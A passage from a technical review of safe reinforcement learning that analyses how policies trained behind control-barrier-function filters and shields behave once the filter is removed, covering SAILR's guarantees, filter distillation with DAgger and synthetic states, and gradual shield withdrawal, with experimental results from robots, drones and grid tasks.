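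The filter's advantage here may arise because the simulator adds the disturbance after the filter has corrected the velocity, so the disturbance can push the agent closer to an obstacle than the filter would have allowed. The agent then experiences some near-failure states, which a filter normally keeps out of the training data, and the filter's corrections let it continue from there instead of crashing.

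The filter's benefits were clearer during training, when both versions with a filter learned faster and avoided violations. A team with a fast simulator may value only the faster learning.

A barrier penalty without a filter doesn't always work, either. Kushwaha and Biron added a penalty based on the squared shortfall from the barrier condition to the actor's loss function. With this penalty but no filter, SAC broke the limits in 62% of cart-pole tracking episodes, about as often as SAC with no safety measure. Their penalty differed from that of Yang and colleagues in form, weight and placement, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

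### CBF-RL on a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation, then ran it in the real world without a filter. A humanoid has too many joints for a barrier function on its full state, so they used a simplified description for each task.

For obstacle avoidance, the barrier function was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as cylinders. The filter and the safety reward acted on the robot's horizontal velocity. In the real test, an operator gave commands that would have driven the robot into obstacles. The robot located the obstacles with a depth camera and changed its own velocity to avoid them.

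On stairs, the robot could catch its toe on the next step, so the barrier function was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the front of that step. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on sensing its own joints and movement. It climbed wooden stairs with steps 14 centimetres high and outdoor concrete stairs of different sizes. It also went up and down steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the CBF additions clipped the steps and stumbled.

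These tests show that a policy trained behind a filter can work on real hardware without one, but not that the filter was necessary, because the real robot never ran a policy trained with the safety reward alone. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty for force on the swinging foot, either of which could have helped on the high steps. The paper gives no success rates for the real-world trials.

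### Advantage-based intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced a method called SAILR that comes with a guarantee for the policy running alone. It needs a backup policy μ, such as braking to a stop, and an estimate Q(s, a) of the risk of taking action a and then letting the backup take over. Risk here means the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, with later failures counting for less. The filter compares the risk of the proposal with the risk of handing over at once:

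A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ)

The filter intervenes if this difference, called the advantage, exceeds a threshold η. Suppose η is 0.05. If braking now carries a 2% risk of a crash, and one more step at the current speed followed by braking carries 10%, the difference is 0.08 and the backup takes over. If the risks are instead 90% and 92%, the difference is 0.02 and the filter allows the extra step. A rule based on total risk would block every action in the second case, even though braking is hardly any safer.

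After an intervention, the backup steers the real system to safety, but in the training data the episode ends at the unsafe proposal with a reward of −1. The agent therefore also loses all the reward it could have collected later. If it was earning 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is about 50, so the total penalty for an intervention is about 51.

#### What the theorem guarantees

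Wagener and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the best possible return in this modified environment, the policy running without the filter satisfies:

risk of the policy ≤ estimated risk of the backup + (η + σ) / (1 − γ) + ε

Both risks are measured from the starting states, and σ is the largest amount by which the estimate Q can understate the risk at any single step.

The unfiltered policy can fail in two ways. It may fail without ever proposing an action that the filter would have blocked. This is no more likely than a failure with the filter on, because the filtered policy takes each permitted action at least as often. Otherwise, it must propose a blocked action before it fails. In the modified environment, every such proposal lowers the score by at least 1 point compared with a policy that avoids it, so a policy that scores within ε of the best proposes a blocked action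 with probability at most ε.

The second step requires every state to have at least one action that the filter permits, so that the agent can always avoid an intervention. A rule based on the advantage meets this condition if η is zero or more, because the action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup. A backup that uses controls the policy lacks, such as an external kill switch, needs a separate check. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't recover from an unsafe state or earn reward there. The backup must be safe when it runs from the starting states, but it needn't be safe everywhere or good at the task.

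The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With γ = 0.99, the threshold term is 100 times η. One version in the experiments used η = 0.08, which adds 8 to the bound and makes it uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1. Even with η and σ at zero and rewards between 0 and 1, ε must be 0.01 or less to keep the added risk to 1%. The return can be as high as 100, so training would have to get within 0.01% of the highest possible return.

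A second bound limits the policy's loss in performance compared with any other policy to at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the other policy would trigger the filter, plus ε. With γ = 0.99 and a 5% chance of triggering the filter, the bound allows a loss of about 10 points out of 100. A filter that blocks the best route to the goal can therefore leave the final policy with much less reward, even after the developer removes the filter.

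The theorem guarantees that the policy rarely makes mistakes without the filter, but not that those mistakes are less serious. Because the training data stop at the first intervention, the policy doesn't learn to recover from a mistake. In this respect, SAILR is no better than methods that leave near-failure states out of the data.

#### What the experiments found

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on two simulated tasks and compared it with methods that train under a limit on expected violations. In the first task, a small robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The backup slowed the robot to a stop. SAILR had fewer violations in training than the other methods, and its policies were safer and earned more reward when they ran without the filter.

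In the second task, a two-legged runner called half-cheetah earned reward for speed, but one part of its body had to stay within a height range. The researchers compared two ways to decide when to intervene. One predicted the height one step ahead, and the other planned 16 steps ahead and compared the risks as described above.

Policies trained with the one-step look-ahead filter committed no violations in training but were consistently unsafe without it, while those trained with the longer look-ahead were consistently safe. Both groups were penalised for every intervention, so a penalty is not enough if the filter intervenes at the wrong moment.

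### When the penalty comes too late or too early

Wagener and colleagues think the one-step filter failed because it sometimes left the agent with no action that avoided an intervention. By the time the filter detected danger, the runner was already falling. The mistake was an action several steps earlier, which drew no penalty at the time.

A choice between two moves illustrates the problem. The first is safe and earns nothing, while the second earns 1 point but leads to a state where every action triggers an intervention. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second move is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the best policy takes it every time. Without the filter, the same policy always ends in an unsafe state.

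A larger penalty solves this example, but discounting weakens any penalty that comes much later. A reward of 1 is worth taking if the intervention follows at least 69 steps later with a penalty of 2, or at least 230 steps later with a penalty of 10. When the researchers varied the penalty for half-cheetah, policies trained with the one-step filter learned to be safe only when the penalty was fairly large, while any penalty above zero was enough with the longer look-ahead. Larger penalties also reduced the policies' reward.

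Filters with this weakness are still in use. The filter that Kushwaha and Biron tested in 2026 looks one step ahead, but a robot running along a corridor needs more than one step to avoid a wall, because it must first turn and then push away. Even with the filter on, 26% of episodes in this task were unsafe.

A penalty can also come too early. Könighofer and colleagues give this as the reason for the limited success of their informed shields in Snake. Early timing alone shouldn't prevent learning, because the agent receives the penalty on the same step as the move and doesn't have to connect it with a crash that never happens. The larger risk is that the filter penalises harmless moves. If a filter starts braking a car at twice the necessary distance, the policy will learn to brake there too and will keep doing so after the filter is removed.

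In a predictable system, a least-restrictive filter correctly waits until the last safe moment to intervene, but it needs an accurate model. Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with a model that set the robot's mass to half its true value. When the filter counted only actual violations as dangerous, the wrong model led to more accidents in training and less safe policies afterwards. Treating states near the limit as partly dangerous made training much safer and more stable.

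Penalising corrections does not help with dangers that the filter doesn't cover, whatever the penalty's weight or timing. In the 3D quadrotor tasks of Kushwaha and Biron, the filter enforced some limits, such as minimum altitude, but not others, such as speed. The policies never broke the enforced limits, but they broke at least one of the others on 6.3% of steps when balancing and 12.6% when tracking. Adding a penalty for violating any limit, and raising its weight until violations became rare, reduced both figures to zero.

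## Training the policy to imitate the filter

A correction penalty makes unsafe proposals less rewarding, but the policy still has to find a better action by trial and error, even though the filter has already computed one. In filter distillation, the developer runs the filter on many states, stores the safe action it returns for each, and trains the policy to output those actions itself. This is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. A filter needs a proposal to correct, so the expert is the filter together with a controller that supplies proposals.

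When the agent is half a metre from a wall, the filter caps its speed at 0.5 metres per second. If the expert's controller proposes anything faster, the label is 0.5. A policy that outputs 10 has an error of 9.5, and each training update moves its output towards 0.5. Action aliasing does not interfere, because the error depends on the policy's own output, not on what the environment does after the correction.

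*Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions* (Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) copies a filter to reduce the computation needed while a boat is moving. The original controller steers the boat around obstacles by solving a quadratic program at every step. To allow for the worst possible wind or current, it must first solve another optimisation problem, which may take too long. The paper therefore trains a small neural network in advance to predict the solution.

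### Why recorded corrections are not enough

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. The developer records states and executed actions while the filter is on, then trains a network to predict the actions from the states by minimising the squared error.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes the basic weakness of imitation learning. Supervised learning assumes that each example comes independently from the same distribution in training and in use. A policy violates this assumption because its actions determine which states it reaches next. A small error leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next error is likely to be larger. Filtered data make this worse because the filter keeps the system out of the states just before a crash, so the recording doesn't include them.

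Gadipudi and colleagues trained implicit Q-learning (IQL) policies only on actions that the filter approved. Without the filter, these policies collided in 8% of episodes.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects labels in the states that the learner itself reaches. Yaghoubi and colleagues apply it to a CBF filter as follows:

1. Let the expert steer, record its actions, and train a first network on them.
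2. Steer with a weighted average of the expert's and the network's actions, reducing the expert's weight in each round.
3. Label every visited state with the expert's action, add these examples to the data and retrain the network.

They repeat the last two steps and keep the network that does best in validation. If the network drifts towards an obstacle, the next round of data shows how the expert would recover from there.

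The drawback is that the agent acts on the network's mistakes during training. Suppose the agent is half a metre from the wall, the expert chooses a speed of 0.5 metres per second, the network chooses 2, and the two are weighted equally. The agent then moves at 1.25 metres per second, two and a half times the safe limit. This does little harm in a simulator, but on a real robot it defeats the purpose of training with a filter.

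One way to avoid the danger is to run DAgger with a filter on. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) does this on a physical car, which can then collect data and retrain without supervision. But the learner visits only states that the filter permits, so near-failures are missing from the data again.

Another way is to let the learner act only when it seems reliable. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (2018) similarly returns control to the expert when the network's estimated uncertainty is too high. Neither signal measures danger directly, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*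 (2021) notes that EnsembleDAgger has had good results but has no formal safety guarantee.

A policy trained with unrestricted DAgger on safe labels may still be unsafe. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained networks with DAgger to drive a simulated racing car. The expert broke the track limits in 31 of 120 episodes on its own and in none with a predictive filter. Networks that copied the unfiltered expert broke the limits in 55 of 360 episodes, and those that copied the filtered expert still did so in 24 of 360.

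Part of the reason may be that squared error penalises safe and unsafe mistakes of the same size equally. If the speed limit and the label are both 0.5 metres per second, outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same error, but only 0.6 is too fast. When a nearest-action filter intervenes, its label lies exactly on the limit, so even a small error can make the action unsafe.

Cao and Borrelli therefore follow each training step towards the expert's action with up to eight safety steps, which move the network's own output towards the nearest action the filter would allow. If the filter allows at most 0.5, an output of 0.6 moves towards 0.5 and an output of 0.4 is left unchanged. Networks trained this way to copy the *unfiltered* expert broke the limits in only 7 of 720 episodes and drove slightly faster laps than those that copied the filtered one. Adding the same correction to the imitation loss as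 a weighted penalty was less effective, with 21 violations in 360 episodes at the best weight.

The improvement came mostly from the data. Cao and Borrelli took the final data set from a run with safety steps and trained new networks on it by plain imitation. These networks broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for networks trained on data from a run without safety steps. The same expert labeled both data sets, so they differed in which states they contained.

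### Labelling states that no robot has visited

DAgger can only label states it has visited, but a filter can compute a label for any state a programmer specifies. Gadipudi and colleagues use this to teach a policy about near-collisions without causing any. They call the method off-support safety-filter distillation; "off-support" states are those missing from the recorded data.

The robots are discs with a radius of 15 centimetres, and they cross a 10-metre-square arena with two or four round obstacles. In the training layout, the robots start on a circle and each has its goal on the opposite side, so they all meet in the middle. During training, a single filter corrects all the robots' actions together.

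The main reason to remove this joint filter is the computation and communication it requires. Each pair of robots that might collide adds a constraint to the quadratic program, and the number of pairs grows from 3 in a team of three to 190 in a team of twenty. The median solution time is only 0.3 milliseconds for three robots, so removing the filter saves hardly any computing time, but for twenty it rises to 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step. The filter also needs every robot's position and proposed action before it can start. The distilled policy needs no communication and takes about 0.6 milliseconds per robot at any team size.

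#### Learning the task from executed actions

IQL teaches the policy the navigation task. Write a′ for the executed action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward. The algorithm fits an action value Q and a state value V:

Q(s, a′) ≈ r + γ V(s′)

V(s) ≈ a high average of Q(s, a′) over the recorded actions

The loss for V weights errors by 0.7 when Q is above V and by 0.3 when Q is below it. This pulls V above the plain average, toward the values of the better recorded actions. Training never requires the critic to estimate the value of an unrecorded action.

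The policy then learns to reproduce the executed actions, each weighted in proportion to exp(3(Q − V)). An action worth 0.5 more than V gets about 20 times the weight of one worth 0.5 less. Gadipudi and colleagues also increase the weight by up to six times on steps where the filter intervened.

#### Learning safety from synthetic states

At each update, the filter also labels 256 states. About 40% are synthetic, 30% come from the recorded data, and 30% are recorded states with random changes to positions and speeds. To make a synthetic state, the program keeps the obstacles and goals of a recorded state but moves robots to within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other. Robots with momentum also get a random speed of up to 2 metres per second towards the hazard.

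In each state, a simple controller proposes an action that moves toward the goal, with some sideways motion around nearby obstacles. The filter corrects this action, and the corrected action is the label the policy learns to imitate. The policy never has to carry out an unsafe action, and none of the training runs had a collision.

The policy minimises a combined loss:

loss = 10 L_executed + 50 (L_label + 10 L_violation)

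L_executed is the weighted squared error on executed actions, and L_label is the squared error on the filter's labels. L_violation is the squared amount by which the policy's action breaks the filter's constraints, so it penalises only errors on the unsafe side. Another term keeps the policy from becoming completely deterministic. The labels are fixed numbers, so training doesn't need a derivative through the filter.

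The filter uses the positions of the whole team, but the deployed policy can use only local sensing. The sensing range is 2.5 metres for robots that control their velocity directly and 3 metres for robots with momentum. The network combines any number of neighbours into a summary of fixed size, so a policy trained with three robots can run on a team of twenty without modification.

### From imitation error to collision probability

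Gadipudi and colleagues prove that accurately imitating the filter limits how unsafe the policy can be without it. The three-step proof applies in full to robots that control their velocity directly.

#### Imitation error limits the violation

Let y be the filter's label in some state and v the policy's action. The filter's safety condition is n·v ≥ c, as before. The imitation error is e = ‖v − y‖, and the violation ν is the amount by which v misses the condition, or zero if v meets it. Since the label itself meets the condition, c − n·y is at most zero, and:

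c − n·v = (c − n·y) + n·(y − v) ≤ ‖n‖ e

The violation is therefore at most ‖n‖ e. The length ‖n‖ is 1 for an obstacle or wall. For a pair of robots it is √2, because both robots' actions count. An imitation error of 0.1 metres per second can thus break an obstacle constraint by at most 0.1, and only if the whole error points towards the obstacle. (If the label can't fully meet the condition, its own shortfall is added to the bound.)

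#### The violation limits the loss of margin

Over one time step of length Δt, the barrier function h satisfies:

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h − Δt ν

Suppose the violation never exceeds ν̄ and the robot starts in the safe set. If h falls below zero, the filter's condition requires the robot to move away from the hazard, and the further h falls, the faster it must move. At h = −ν̄/α, the required retreat is exactly as fast as the largest permitted violation, so h can fall no further:

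h ≥ −ν̄/α

This holds for runs of any length, so the errors don't build up. The policy imitates everything the filter does, including its recoveries.

The filter keeps a margin ρ between the robot and the hazard, so h is zero when the robot is still ρ metres from contact. A collision requires h to fall below −ρ, which cannot happen if the violation always stays below αρ. With α = 2 per second and ρ = 0.1 metres, this limit is 0.2 metres per second.

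A brief larger violation doesn't necessarily cause a collision either. With time steps of 0.05 seconds, a robot that starts at h = 0 and violates the condition by 0.4 metres per second, twice the limit, takes seven steps to use up the margin, so it doesn't hit anything if it corrects itself within a quarter of a second.

#### The coverage assumption

Training makes violations small on average over the labelled states, but the robot may spend its time in different states. The coverage assumption limits this difference by requiring a constant C such that, at every step, the probability that a deployed robot is in any given set of states is at most C times the probability that a state drawn for labelling is in that set. If the mean squared violation over the labelled states is m, then it is at most Cm at each step of deployment.

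For a collision, past violations must add up to more than the margin, with older ones counting for less. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, and it gives:

probability of a collision ≤ C m / (αρ)²

This is the probability for one constraint at one step. Suppose C is 5 and m is 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical violation of 0.02 metres per second, a tenth of the limit. The bound is then 5 × 0.0004 / 0.04 = 0.05, or 5%.

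A 5% bound on the risk at each step is far too loose to certify a long run. The bound for a whole run is the sum of the bounds for its steps, so it reaches 100% after 20 steps, or one second. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and three robots among four obstacles have 27 constraints. Bounding the risk from just one constraint at 1% per episode would require a mean squared violation 5,000 times smaller.

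The actual risk can be much lower than the bound. In scenes with four obstacles and five velocity-controlled robots that use local sensing, the measured violations give a bound of about 4% per step for each obstacle or wall. In tests, 0.7% of episodes contained a collision.

The study also measured the smallest C that held for the mean squared violations. In the training scenes, it was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls but as high as 8 for pairs of velocity-controlled robots. It can be below 1 because many labelled states are more dangerous than the states robots usually reach. A value measured in one setting may not hold in another. When the five-robot policies ran with sixteen robots, the mean squared violation was roughly ten times its value over the labelled states, and 16.3% of episodes had a collision.

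The theory is more useful for comparing policies. Across 21 velocity-controlled policies, the distillation loss had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the collision rate. A developer can therefore use the loss to choose between policies before running any of them unfiltered.

#### Local sensing and momentum

With local sensing, some imitation error is unavoidable because the joint filter's label for one robot depends on its neighbour's proposed action, which the robot can't observe. Gadipudi and colleagues solve this by making each robot responsible for half of the constraint it shares with a neighbour. If every robot keeps the violation of its own half below αρ/2, where α is the gain and ρ is the pair margin, no two robots collide. The study uses a gain of 3 and a pair margin of 0.2 metres, so the limit is 0.3 metres per second.

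For robots with momentum, the bound has an extra term because the robot keeps moving between control steps. In simulation, a robot made to pass an obstacle at the worst angle lost 0.08 to 0.10 metres of clearance, nearly all of its 0.1-metre margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on tests for these robots. The drone flights and the tests with up to twenty robots used policies for robots with momentum, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results.

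### Tests with the filter off

Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, which adds a barrier-based penalty to the reward. Each entry gives the share of episodes with a collision, then the share of robots that reached their goals:

| Scene | Sensing | Distilled, velocity control | Distilled, momentum | CBF-RL, velocity control | CBF-RL, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | full | 0.3% / 99.3% | 0% / 100% | 0.3% / 99.3% | 4.0% / 97.3% |
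| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | local | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 99.3% | 2.7% / 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | full | 0% / 100% | 0.3% / 100% | 3.3% / 94.3% | 23.7% / 100% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | local | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 5.7% / 37.7% | 22.7% / 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | full | 7.3% / 99.7% | 8.3% / 98.9% | 20.7% / 0.2% | 67.3% / 12.4% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | local | 0% / 95.4% | 0% / 93.4% | 4.7% / 0% | 44.0% / 11.4% |

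With local sensing, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across the six settings. With only 300 episodes per setting, the true collision rate in any one setting could still be as high as about 1%.

Policies trained by the same method with full observation collided in 7.3% and 8.3% of episodes in the hardest scenes. They cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, where the policies with local sensing waited. The difference is more likely due to the network's design than to sensing range, although Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer. The two sets of policies used different kinds of network, and the network designed for local sensing also had no collisions in the hardest scene with momentum when trained with an unlimited range.

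The comparison with CBF-RL also has limits. Even with the filter on, its policies reached at most 13% of their goals with three robots and four obstacles, so the reward was unsuitable for crowded scenes. The team tried three penalty weights, with one training run each. The largest worked best, so a larger one might have reduced collisions further. They also trained CBF-RL with SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues had used PPO.

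#### Larger teams and real drones

Policies trained on three robots with momentum had no collisions in teams of up to eight. When starting points and goals were random, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen robots and in 3.3% with twenty. Over 99% of the robots still reached their goals. Removing the filter saves the most computing time in the largest teams, where the policy is also least safe without it.

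The team also flew three or five small quadrotors at a fixed height, without a filter or retraining. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. In the other, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles and the policy steered them into each other. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a computer on the ground ran the policy. Three of the flights used virtual obstacles. In the rest, the drones' software treated each obstacle as nearly twice its actual width, which left room for error.

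### Which part of the method matters most

Gadipudi and colleagues removed parts of the method in the hardest setting with momentum and local sensing. They then tested each policy with three robots, as in training, and with sixteen:

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
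| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| IQL only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| SAC only | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

Distillation had the largest effect on safety. Adding it to SAC reduced the collision rate with three robots from 98.3% to zero, even though SAC still learned from proposed actions and could overvalue unsafe ones. Replacing SAC with IQL made a large difference only without distillation. With distillation and sixteen robots, the collision rate was 7% for IQL and 13% for SAC, but this is weak evidence for IQL because each method had only three training runs.

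With sixteen robots, distillation alone was the safest choice, but it can't improve on the simple controller that supplies the proposals. Adding IQL let more of the robots reach their goals but also led to more collisions.

The balance between reaching goals and avoiding collisions also depends on the weight of distillation in the loss. Reducing it from 50 to 10 raised the share of goals reached by three robots from 93.4% to 97.9%, still without collisions. With sixteen robots, however, the same change raised collisions from 7% to 36%. Tests with only three robots would therefore favor the lower weight and miss this problem. Raising the weight from 50 to 100 reduced collisions among sixteen robots to 1.3%, with almost no change in goals reached.

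These tests don't show how much the synthetic states contribute by themselves, because removing distillation also removes the labels on recorded states and the penalty for violations. A comparison with a policy distilled only on recorded states would have separated these effects. Training another policy with DAgger in the simulator would have shown whether synthetic states work as well as those the learner reaches through its own mistakes.

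### What other methods guarantee

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, prove a result that does not depend on probabilities. To leave the safe set, a system must cross its boundary. They therefore require a labelled state close to every point on the boundary, and use an expert that is more cautious than an ordinary CBF filter. If the expert is cautious enough, the learned controller keeps the system in a slightly larger set:

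h ≥ −(L r + M)² / (2 φ α)

M is the largest imitation error on the labelled states, and L limits how quickly the controller's output changes with the state. The system is always within a distance r of a labelled state, and φ measures part of the expert's extra caution. The pendulum experiment uses φ = 2 and α = 1. With those values and L r + M = 0.2, h never falls below −0.01.

This removes the coverage assumption but requires a much larger data set. A grid over the boundary is practical for a pendulum, which has two state variables, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. L is also hard to determine for a neural network. Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum and a car, both steered from simulated camera images, and neither left the safe set. But for the car, they chose a less cautious expert than the theorem would probably require.

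Cao and Borrelli's guarantee covers only the states in the training data, and it requires that a safety step mainly change the actions that need correcting. The racing task did not meet this requirement. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps needed a correction, and most of the change in the network's output fell on states that were already safe. Cao and Borrelli regard a filter at deployment as a sensible fallback. Yaghoubi and colleagues leave proving the safety of their network to future work.

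Distillation can also replace a filter with one that needs less information. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, trained a network to correct the proposals of other navigation policies using only camera images and the robot's speed. The original filter needs the exact positions of obstacles and people, which are available only in simulation. They labelled states from both filtered and unfiltered runs, and restricted the original filter to people who had appeared in the camera's recent images, since the network couldn't learn to react to people missing from its input.

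In simulation, the robots avoided collisions in 53.0% of trials without a filter, 91.5% with the original filter and 86.1% with the learned one. On a real robot, the learned filter raised the number of collision-free trials from 39 to 71 out of 90, but it has no formal guarantee.

Other methods keep an exact safety calculation at deployment but reduce the computation it requires. *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots* (2022) trains a network to imitate a slow planner, then corrects the network's output with a filter that uses a simpler model and a shorter planning horizon. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds the barrier constraints into the network itself, so every output satisfies them without a separate quadratic program. This avoids imitation error at the safety limit, but the controller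 still needs a valid barrier function and accurate state information.

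## Withdrawing the filter gradually during training

Distillation teaches a policy what the filter would do without letting the policy make the mistakes. In a simulator, where mistakes do no physical damage, a developer can instead switch the filter off for part of the training time and gradually increase that share.

### How the schedule works

At each decision, the filter acts with probability p and otherwise lets the proposed action through. The developer starts with p at 1 and lowers it to 0. With a post-posed filter, the policy then trains in a mixture of the filtered and the original environment:

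P_p(s′ | s, a) = p P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) + (1 − p) P(s′ | s, a)

Once p drops below 1, an unsafe proposal no longer has the same expected result as its correction, so the policy can learn to tell them apart. Suppose a crash scores 100 points less than the corrected action. At p = 0.9, proposing the unsafe action lowers the score by 10 points on average. This works like a correction penalty, except that its size depends on the damage, so the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. The drawback is that the policy has to crash to learn from it.

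With a preemptive shield, the agent can choose a blocked action only when the mask is off, and it then receives the full 100-point penalty. The action's score, which a permanent mask would leave untrained, then starts to fall.

### Six tasks with a fading shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this schedule on six grid-based tasks in which the agent can't observe everything it needs to know. In one, a rover must cross the grid without running out of fuel. In another, the agent must find its way through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. In the other four, the agent must collect valuable rocks but not dangerous ones, escape from a faster robot, get past patrolling robots, or catch a robot before it leaves the grid.

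The shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given what it has observed and done. It permits an action only if the agent can still reach the goal and be certain of avoiding disaster, whichever of those states it is in. Computing the shield requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

The main experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm that waits until an episode ends and then adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. Some agents had the shield for the first 1,000 episodes, after which the researchers removed it either suddenly or gradually. All the agents continued learning to the end. The numbers of violations, averaged over the six tasks, were:

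| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

(The paper labels these figures "per episode", but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals over 5,000 episodes.)

After learning, agents that never had a shield violated the specification in about 20% of episodes, those whose shield was removed suddenly in 10%, and those whose shield was removed gradually in 0.1%. These averages could hide large differences between tasks. For example, an average of 502 violations per task would also result from a 60% violation rate in one task and no violations in the other five.

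It's unclear how gradually the shield was removed, because Carr and colleagues write that p falls from 1 to 0 "by learning rate α" but don't say how often it falls. They list a learning rate of 0.03 for REINFORCE. If p drops by that amount after every episode, the shield is gone within 34 episodes. If it drops once every 100 episodes, which is how often they evaluated the policy, the removal takes about 3,400 of the remaining 4,000 episodes.

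The shield would have prevented many violations during the slow fade, but this can't explain most of the gap between 1,867 violations with sudden removal and 27 with the slow fade. After sudden removal, agents violated the specification in 47% of the remaining episodes. If the agents in the slow fade had been equally unsafe whenever the shield was off, they would have had around 1,100 violations. So their policies must have learned, from very few failures, to avoid unsafe actions.

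One plausible reason is that when an episode ends in disaster, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all the actions that led up to it, including the good ones. After sudden removal, disasters are frequent enough to undo much of what the agent learned with the shield. During gradual removal, most episodes still succeed, so the occasional disaster does less damage.

### Whether the agents "remain safe"

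The paper's abstract says that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting", which allows the developer to disable the shield. This is far from true when the shield is removed suddenly, since agents then committed a violation in one of every ten episodes. Gradual removal makes the claim nearly true, with one violation per thousand episodes. But even that rate fails the paper's definition of safety, which requires the probability of reaching a bad state to be exactly zero. The body of the paper, unlike the abstract, states that gradual removal does not prevent all violations.

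More training would not necessarily eliminate the remaining violations, because without the shield the agent is only penalized for hitting a trap, not prevented from doing so. In the maze, hitting a trap loses 1,000 points, reaching the exit earns 1,000 and each move loses 1. A shortcut that saves ten moves therefore raises the expected score if the risk of hitting a trap is below about 0.5%. Carr and colleagues describe an unshielded agent making this kind of choice. It was unsure which of several cells it was in, and estimated a value of 784 for going south and 733 for going west. It moved south twice and hit a trap.

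The researchers had a milder use in mind, for cases where the shield is stricter than necessary and entering a forbidden state is "unfortunate but not safety-critical". Their shield can be very strict because it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of disaster. In the rover task, it kept sending the agent back to recharge, and when episodes were very short, an agent without a shield did better by risking an empty battery. In the main experiment, however, gradual removal let agents run without the shield but didn't raise the reward above what agents earned with it on.

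Even that benefit is incomplete, because the agents in the reward comparison kept a state estimator, which lists the states they could be in and relies on the same model as the shield. The trained policy cannot run without the estimator, which provides part of its input.

### Why sudden removal beat never having a shield

In Snake, agents trained with a shield played worse without it than agents that had never had one. Carr's agents did better without their shield than agents that had never had one, partly because they kept learning for another 4,000 episodes after it was removed. Nearly half of those episodes included a violation, which gave the agents plenty of evidence about danger. Könighofer and colleagues froze the Snake policies before testing them without a shield, so those agents never got this evidence.

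The other difference is how hard it is to find the reward. A Snake agent soon comes across apples, whereas in Carr's tasks the main reward comes only at the end, and an untrained agent rarely gets there. In the maze, a random agent without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. Random agents escape the faster robot about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. An agent that has already reached the goal with the shield's help has a route it can improve once the shield is removed, while an agent that has met only disasters knows little about what to do instead.

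Carr and colleagues' experiment with easier versions of the tasks supports this explanation. When the agents could observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in every task, even without a shield. A temporary shield should therefore help most where agents rarely find any reward without one. Huang and Ontañón's strategy-game results suggest the same for action masks.

### What a fade costs

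Suppose an episode contains d dangerous decisions and the policy proposes an unsafe action in a fraction u of them. The average number of unsafe actions that reach the environment is:

(1 − p) × u × d

With 20 dangerous decisions and unsafe proposals 30% of the time, this comes to 0.6 per episode at p = 0.9 and 6 at p = 0, provided that an unsafe action doesn't end the episode. If it does, the result also depends on whether the developer decides at random for each action or for each whole episode:

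| p | Average unsafe actions per episode | Episodes with an unsafe action, filter drawn for each decision | Episodes with an unsafe action, filter drawn for each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 46% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 96% | 50% |
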